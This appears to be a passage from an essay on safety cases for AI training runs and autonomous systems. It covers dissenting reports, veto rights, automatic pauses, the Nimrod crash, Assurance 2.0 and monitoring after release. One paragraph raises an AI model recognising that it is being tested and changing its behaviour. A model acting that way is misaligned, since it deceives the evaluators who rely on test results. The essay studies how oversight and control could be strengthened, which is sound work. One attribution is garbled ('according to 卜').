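1. The team in charge of a training run writes the safety case. It covers how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
2. Somebody else writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
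3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

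The veto and the dissenting report are stronger than a simple sign-off. An automatic pause that only required someone to acknowledge the alert wouldn't have stopped the run in the September incident, because a staff member acknowledged the alert after three minutes and the run still continued for more than two hours. The run should pause unless somebody resolves the alert or decides, with a recorded reason, that it can continue.

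The comparison with aviation is also difficult statistically, because the rule of three applies only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. A model can change considerably during training, so last week's results may not apply to the current version. Under the guidelines, staff should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. If it does, three million tests without a failure could provide almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

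### When the decision comes first

A company usually writes a safety case for a product it has spent a lot of money on and wants to release. Its staff can choose the evidence that supports release and explain away the rest. The document may persuade outsiders, and the staff themselves, more than a plain list of test results would.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that it left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years, and they came to treat the work as a paperwork exercise.

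SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), guidance from a British group of safety specialists, uses terms like "appropriate" so that it can apply to many industries. This loose wording leaves somebody to decide what is appropriate, and the developer will often be the first to do so.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want a stricter argument in which each step is deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. "The robot passed 500 corner tests, so it is safe at corners" fails this standard. The developers must also claim that the tests covered every kind of corner in the building, and find evidence for that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this approach can take more evidence. It also gives a sceptical reader specific claims to challenge.

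The Nimrod case also had independent review, which is the most common reply to the objection. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, signed off the work, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for doing so. A reviewer needs time and access to find problems, and must be able to report them without losing the next contract.

OpenAI's dissenting report has a similar weakness, because its author works for the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment staff whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but a dissenting report is worth little if its author expects to suffer for writing it. OpenAI's guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the claims,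 according to 卜. This access would help most if the auditors could also publish their findings.

Another reply is to limit the conditions in which the system can operate. A developer that can't show that a car is safe in snow can keep it off the road when it snows, and the safety case no longer has to cover snow. This is an honest way to deal with missing evidence, provided that the car can detect when it is outside the permitted conditions. Koopman asks who or what responds when the system leaves its stated environment. With no driver, the car has to notice when snow starts and reach somewhere safe, and the developer needs evidence that it can do both.

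Monitoring after release can disprove even a persuasive claim that a system is reliable. It works quickly when errors are frequent and visible. For a fatal fault that appears once in 100 million miles, it may take years, and the first evidence will be a death. Monitoring is therefore a much better argument for releasing an agent if people can undo its mistakes.

The developer also has to act on what the monitoring finds. In Austin, the school district's reports contradicted any claim that Waymo's cars reliably stopped for school buses, but Waymo kept the cars on the roads. A stronger safety case would have stated beforehand how many such reports would lead Waymo to withdraw them.
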